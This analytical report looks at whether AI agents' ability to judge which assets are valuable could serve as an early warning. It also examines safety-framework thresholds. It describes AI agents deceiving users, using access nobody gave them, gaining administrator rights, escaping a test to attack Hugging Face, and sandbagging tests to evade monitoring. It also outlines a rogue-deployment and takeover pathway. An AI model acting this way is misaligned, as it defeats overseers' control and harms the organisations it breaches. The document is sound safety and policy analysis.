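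METR assessed agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

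METR concluded that the agents were plausibly able and motivated to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

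These findings are evidence that agents don't strictly need good value judgement to start a small rogue deployment, because they could plausibly have done so with weak strategic judgement. But strategic judgement is broader than value judgement, so an agent might plan poorly and still recognise which accounts matter. Weak judgement may also help explain why the agents couldn't have sustained anything larger.

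### Power-seeking

Recognising leverage points is probably more important for seizing power than for sabotage or exfiltration. But an agent that follows a crude rule, such as collecting every password and preferring administrator accounts, will often gain control without understanding the organisation, for much the same reason that POWER is higher in positions with more options.

OpenAI's agents gave some evidence of this in July. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access, information and credentials that might help the group. One noted that a line of research wouldn't help its own task, but that the group might get a "generic route" out of it. Between July 13 and July 19, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

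The agents gathered resources that they thought would be useful for many purposes, as theories of power-seeking predict. But they did this while trying to cheat on a test, and Wijk and colleagues don't attribute the Hugging Face attack to a desire for long-term power. An agent that wanted lasting control would have to look for different things, such as accounts that would still work after its test ended.

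People can also give agents power directly. A company that puts an agent in charge of its network has already identified the leverage points and given the agent access to them. The agent's ability to explore an unfamiliar system then matters much less than how it uses that access.

### How often agents use access they were not given

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and behaviour, record agents using access that nobody gave them. METR collected incidents from system cards, other public reports and companies' private disclosures, along with cases of cheating in its own tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and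 some gained privileges they weren't supposed to have.

METR keeps a running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five incidents involve elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

These counts can't be turned into frequencies without knowing how many runs produced them. Two reviews of the incidents that reached real systems do give rates. By Anthropic's initial count, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in about one in 23,500 runs. AISI found unauthorised actions in about one in 12 runs.

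AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. AISI gave its agents internet access, while Claude had it only by mistake. AISI also counted unauthorised actions that didn't amount to breaking into anything. Both reviews covered cybersecurity tests, so neither rate would apply to an agent doing office work.

OpenAI describes a case from training unrelated to hacking, in which it told an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to reach the original package, and copied that into its answer. It briefly asked itself whether this was allowed, then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine." The agent used access it hadn't been given and copied something out, but it already knew from the task what was valuable.

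Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk that its models will sabotage work or otherwise cause serious harm. Outsiders have reviewed some of these reports, with varying access. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of a later company-wide report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. A review on those terms can test Anthropic's reasoning, but not whether its records of model behaviour are complete.

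### Whether it would work as an early warning

The best reason to monitor value judgement is that it could distinguish an agent capable of targeted harm from one that can only do indiscriminate damage. An evaluator can also measure it without letting the agent attack anything. In the dairy test, for example, the agent only has to name the items that matter. If METR is right that strategic judgement lagged behind technical skill, poor judgement may still be one of the limits on what agents can do.

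A sceptic could reply that value judgement comes with ordinary competence in software and security. AISI's results show many abilities improving together. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, it rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. RepliBench scores also rose. If value judgement follows the same trend, measuring it separately may add little.

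Suppose that 95% of models capable of targeted sabotage would pass a test of value judgement, but so would 90% of models incapable of it. Passing would multiply the odds that a model is capable by 95/90, or about 1.06, so a pass would be almost uninformative. Failing would halve the odds. The test would therefore be most useful for reassurance, when a model fails it. But evaluators can trust a failure less than a pass, because the model may have refused to answer or underperformed on purpose.

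METR's findings partly answer the sceptic. Agents that could do weeks of expert programming were still weak at strategic judgement, so abilities don't all improve at the same rate. We don't know whether value judgement in particular lags behind, because nobody appears to have published scores for it alongside scores for general ability. Such a comparison would show whether the separate test predicts anything that a programming benchmark doesn't.

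Timing is a more serious problem, because agents may become dangerous while their judgement is still poor. The models that took over whole simulated networks with Incalmo, for example, relied on a program to recognise credentials. If judgement is instead the last ability agents develop, an evaluator who detects it will have little time to act.

A gradually rising score could still give an evaluator some warning. RepliBench scores took more than two years to go from under 5% to over 60%. But on The Last Ones, the leading models took only about three months to go from a first complete run to nearly finishing on average. The order in which abilities appear may also differ between harms. Value judgement could develop too late to warn of a small rogue deployment but early enough to warn of an agent that can find the few critical machines in a large company.

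The third objection is that a capability score doesn't measure what an agent will choose to do. AISI writes that a perfect score on RepliBench, its own benchmark, wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being asked. In its testing up to late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves unasked.

This objection matters less for misuse, because a criminal supplies the motive. It is largely correct for agents acting on their own, but an agent's propensities can change quickly with its circumstances. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents built on publicly available models attacked the organisation they were working for, and in some cases gained higher privileges or took secrets out. Irregular thinks the agents' freedom to act, obstacles in their surroundings and feedback between agents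 contributed to this. OpenAI similarly found that some of its agents pursued riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into ExploitGym. A company that relies on a model's good behaviour in one setting would therefore still want to know what it could do in another.

Training can also develop the ability and the tendency together. During a training run that contributed to OpenAI's internal research model, the probing that training rewarded became more common. A model trained this way could learn where useful things tend to be and also learn to look for them. A rising value-judgement score would then be a reason to examine the model's training, but would not by itself be evidence of harmful intent.

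### How close July came to a loss of control

Cotra (2026), one of the three outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is measuring from the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program would pass.

The 50% figure is an estimate of how far agents have come towards a takeover, not the probability of one. She bases it on the number of agents involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their goals were, and how much they deceived people. She argues that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and compromise the company's security, while the company handed them more of its work. Eventually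 they could control the development of future models, at a time when governments and armed forces depended on AI.

On this view, the remaining gap is mostly in what agents want to do. Cotra says the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. She expects the necessary capability to arrive anyway, and thinks agents will probably be able to establish a hidden, persistent deployment by about the end of February 2027, six months after her post. That forecast is easier to assess than the 50% figure, because nobody has defined a scale that runs from editing a test to taking over the world.

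Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that the agents went rogue. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She argues that attributing autonomy or intent to the models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

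Khlaaf is right that better isolation could have stopped the attack, and OpenAI has acknowledged weaknesses in its safeguards. But poor isolation only explains why the agents could get out. It doesn't explain why hundreds of them went to Hugging Face when nobody had told them to. Whether that counts as intent depends partly on how the word is defined, but agents can rank targets and act on the ranking either way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

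The damage also depended on the target. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the damage might have been far greater if the agents had picked a more critical target with weaker security, such as a bank or hospital. It lists attacks by agents that were discovered later, on a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, neither of which did significant damage. Better judgement of what is valuable wouldn't have sent the July agents to a hospital unless they expected to find something there that would help them pass their test, and it might have kept them away from Hugging Face.

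## Thresholds in safety frameworks and regulation

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each one, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. As of early December 2026, the frameworks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic include the ability to judge what is valuable only as part of something broader, such as situational awareness, autonomous hacking or sabotage. None of them names it as an ability to measure.

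### The closest wording

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) comes closest to setting a threshold for judging what is valuable in an unfamiliar environment. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. One of them, Stealth and Situational Awareness, replaced earlier levels for instrumental reasoning (working out what steps would serve a goal).

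A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". This requires an agent to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones, which is a large part of value judgement. But a model could also fit the definition by noticing that somebody is monitoring it, without knowing which database the company depends on. The level also requires stealth, so an agent that found every important account on a network but couldn't get past basic oversight would fall below it.

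Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, criticises the definition in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* as notably vague. It is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level, although this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

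A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with what attackers could do without generative AI. A model's ability to judge what is valuable therefore counts toward the threshold only if it makes attackers more harmful, and a criminal who already knows the victim's business would gain little from it. Google doesn't appear to have declared which of these levels Gemini 4, its current model, has reached.

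### Attacks planned from a goal alone

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The second criterion involves value judgement, because an agent that has only a goal must work out which systems and accounts would serve it.

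On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI had already paused some work on Astra in August, which shows that a company acts earlier if it responds when it can't rule out a danger than if it waits for confirmation.

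Most of the evidence for the Critical rating concerns finding and exploiting flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a browser and an operating system to attack and let it work without advice. It broke into the official release of the browser after about 41 hours in total, and gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. The experts chose both targets, so Astra didn't have to decide what was worth attacking.

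Irregular's tests of long attack scenarios are more relevant to planning from a goal. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But in a separate set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating therefore depends partly on the company's own view of what counts as hardened, and is weak evidence about whether Astra can judge what is valuable.

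OpenAI plans to replace the thresholds. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for going beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

### Access to sensitive assets

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one automated research, and one misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

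Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. The main example is AI used inside AI companies, where it could influence how they train its successors.

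The threshold is worded in terms of an agent's access, not its ability to recognise what is valuable. An agent could therefore cross it without exploring an unfamiliar system, if its employer had given it the access and told it what everything was for. The ability to judge what is valuable could still matter when a developer argues that its system is safe. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage, and suggests supporting it with tests showing that models lack the ability to do so unnoticed. A developer could cite a model's poor judgement of what is valuable as one reason it lacks that ability.

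This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic says it changed the policy because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone.

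In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold at the time for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent decision for its Claude 5.2 models.

### What regulation adds

Companies can choose to follow the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four kinds of risk, including cyber offence and loss of control, and to define their own risk tiers. An agent's ability to judge what is valuable in an unfamiliar environment could contribute to either of those risks, but the Code doesn't appear to name it.

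METR (2025) published a template for companies that draws mainly on this chapter. It has separate parts for identifying risks and setting risk tiers, with placeholders for the company to fill in. METR warns that the template doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Companies can largely reuse their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary for the EU Code and the document that California's AI transparency law requires. When it was published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. If a company's own framework has no threshold for value judgement, its legal documents probably won't have one either.

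### Precursors as earlier tripwires

Company thresholds mostly apply to the dangerous ability itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such abilities tripwires, because reaching one would trigger the need for strong and possibly costly safeguards. Pistillo and Stix propose putting tripwires earlier, on the simpler skills that lead to the dangerous ability. In their burglary example, evaluators would report skill with tools before anyone could pick a lock.

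Apollo Research proposes sorting the skills that lead up to a dangerous ability into zones, based on how close each is to that ability. Developers would report these skills to government AI safety institutes before releasing a model. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as a skill approached the danger zone, and would alert one another when a model reached it. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* for including the same skills in companies' own frameworks, so that safeguards could increase in smaller steps.

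For value judgement, naming the payroll file in the 12-item dairy test might belong in an outer zone, while picking out the few critical machines among a company's thousands would be much closer to targeted sabotage.

Google's new tracked levels also add an earlier trigger, but they mark the point where a model could cause a lesser harm, while a precursor may be harmless by itself. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for less advanced developers, sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below its hazardous ones. It begins with low-effort preliminary tests so that a developer doesn't need to fully evaluate every model.

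The main difficulty with precursors is showing that they predict anything. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, Apollo Research tested this for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The researchers compared models' results on simpler tests with their results on tests of scheming itself. The simpler tests had low to medium predictive power. Their easy versions were somewhat useful, but their hard versions were uninformative or misleading.

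The researchers concluded that their precursors clearly did not predict scheming reliably enough for use in safety frameworks. They had only a small set of tests, and value judgement might predict targeted sabotage better than those precursors predicted scheming. But nobody appears to have published a similar check for value judgement, so a company that adopted it as a tripwire would be guessing that it predicts sabotage.

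Someone would also have to decide what score counts as crossing the threshold. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when setting preliminary thresholds for three new biology tests, and still describes the task as difficult. Those tests compare a model's predictions with laboratory measurements, whereas the correct answers in a test of value judgement depend on whose goal the agent is serving. No published evidence links a particular score on such a test to an ability to do harm.

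Every competent security assistant would also cross a low threshold, because ranking assets is part of its job. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but leave less time to respond to a real one.

### Scores, experts, whole attacks and incidents

Companies and evaluators have published four main kinds of evidence that could serve as a threshold.

| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | When it comes |
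|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Fast improvement in a particular skill | Skills the tasks don't require | Often months before serious harm, until models reach the maximum score |
| Parity with human experts | An ability to replace scarce expertise | Harm from many cheap agents that are each weaker than an expert | Around the time a model can do an expert's work |
| A completed attack in a test | Whether separate skills work together | Which skill was the limit, and how agents behave outside the test | When the ability exists, but possibly before anyone uses it |
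| An observed incident | What agents do in real conditions | Attacks that nobody detects | After unauthorised access or other harm |

Benchmark scores gave OpenAI useful warning in 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then planned as though each new model could reach the High level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026.

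By September, OpenAI had stopped using those challenges because newer models did so well on them. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. Under a threshold based on the score alone, this would have counted as success at the assigned task.

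One of OpenAI's biology tests has an indicative threshold for expert parity of 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 people with PhDs. Astra scored 48.4%. Because the group is so small, the threshold depends on only one or two people's scores. A similar threshold for value judgement would need a human baseline, and nobody appears to have published one. Outside experts might also be the wrong comparison, because even an organisation's own staff often don't know everything that depends on an asset.

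AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones, a test attack, in April 2026, about three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three months is enough time to improve the isolation of a test environment, but perhaps not to develop a new evaluation, agree on a threshold and build safeguards around it.

The intrusion came before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical. Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target as OpenAI defines the term. It is also possible that hundreds of cooperating agents did what no single agent could, in which case a threshold for one agent working alone would not have covered the danger.

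Even a threshold that measures the right thing can be checked too late. Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but most of the agents in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Google also assesses risk during development, which could catch such a model earlier. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

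Incidents can lead to better tests. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added surrounding security infrastructure as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra was less inclined to attack in those conditions, although OpenAI acknowledges that models may be able to tell they are being tested. The result isn't evidence that Astra failed to see how useful the infrastructure would be.

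### Whether earlier tests had pointed to the attack

On July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the research organisation Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents' technical ability should not have been a surprise. Epoch AI acknowledged that the details would have been hard to predict, but argued that expert assessments and five sets of tests had already shown that leading models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards disabled.

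The tests were ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and two of Irregular's benchmarks. AISI found that both Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Both models scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's own index, which combines results from several cyber benchmarks.

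This is a strong argument about technical ability. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, and the tests had shown that models could find and combine such flaws. Epoch made the argument after the attack, but the test results it relied on were older.

The argument is much weaker for the choice of Hugging Face. In all five sets of tests, the evaluators supplied the target or the final objective, and none measured whether an agent stuck on an impossible task would think of an outside company that might hold something useful. Epoch itself treats the agents' decision to attack as a separate and very important part of the incident. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, also treats the incident as both misalignment and dangerous capability.

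Others had expected cyber risks to build up more slowly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, described the Critical cyber threshold as sounding "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing that version of the framework, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that threshold. The critique also considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes, at least for models a company could withdraw, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it grew. That reasoning applies better to criminals using a public product than to July's attack, which came from inside OpenAI.

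Cotra's post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is mostly about the agents' behaviour, while Epoch's argument is about their skills. The two conflict less than the post's title suggests, because someone could have predicted the skills accurately and still been surprised by the behaviour.

### Whether an early threshold still has a use

One argument against testing value judgement separately is that it is too late for such a test to serve as a warning, because agents have already broken into a real company that they chose themselves. A test of a whole attack also covers value judgement, provided the network gives the agent real choices. Evaluators' time might be better spent on isolation and monitoring, which protect against agents whether their judgement is good or bad, though these are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running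 the monitored models.

The other answer is that the July attack was only one kind of harm. It doesn't show that an agent could find the few critical machines in a large, cluttered company and disable them before anyone noticed. A threshold for value judgement could still be reached before agents gain that ability.

An early test could also help with models that are behind the leaders. Epoch cited estimates that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had cyber abilities similar to those of proprietary models released four to seven months earlier. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an early test would be more valuable for such a model than for one that a company can switch off.

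AI companies could use the same test internally to help decide how much access to give an agent. Anthropic expects early safety arguments for such agents to rely heavily on limits to what the agents can do. Evidence that an agent can't tell which systems matter would support such an argument, but only if the agent tried its best on the test. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. A low score from a model like Astra would therefore be a poor reason to give it more access.
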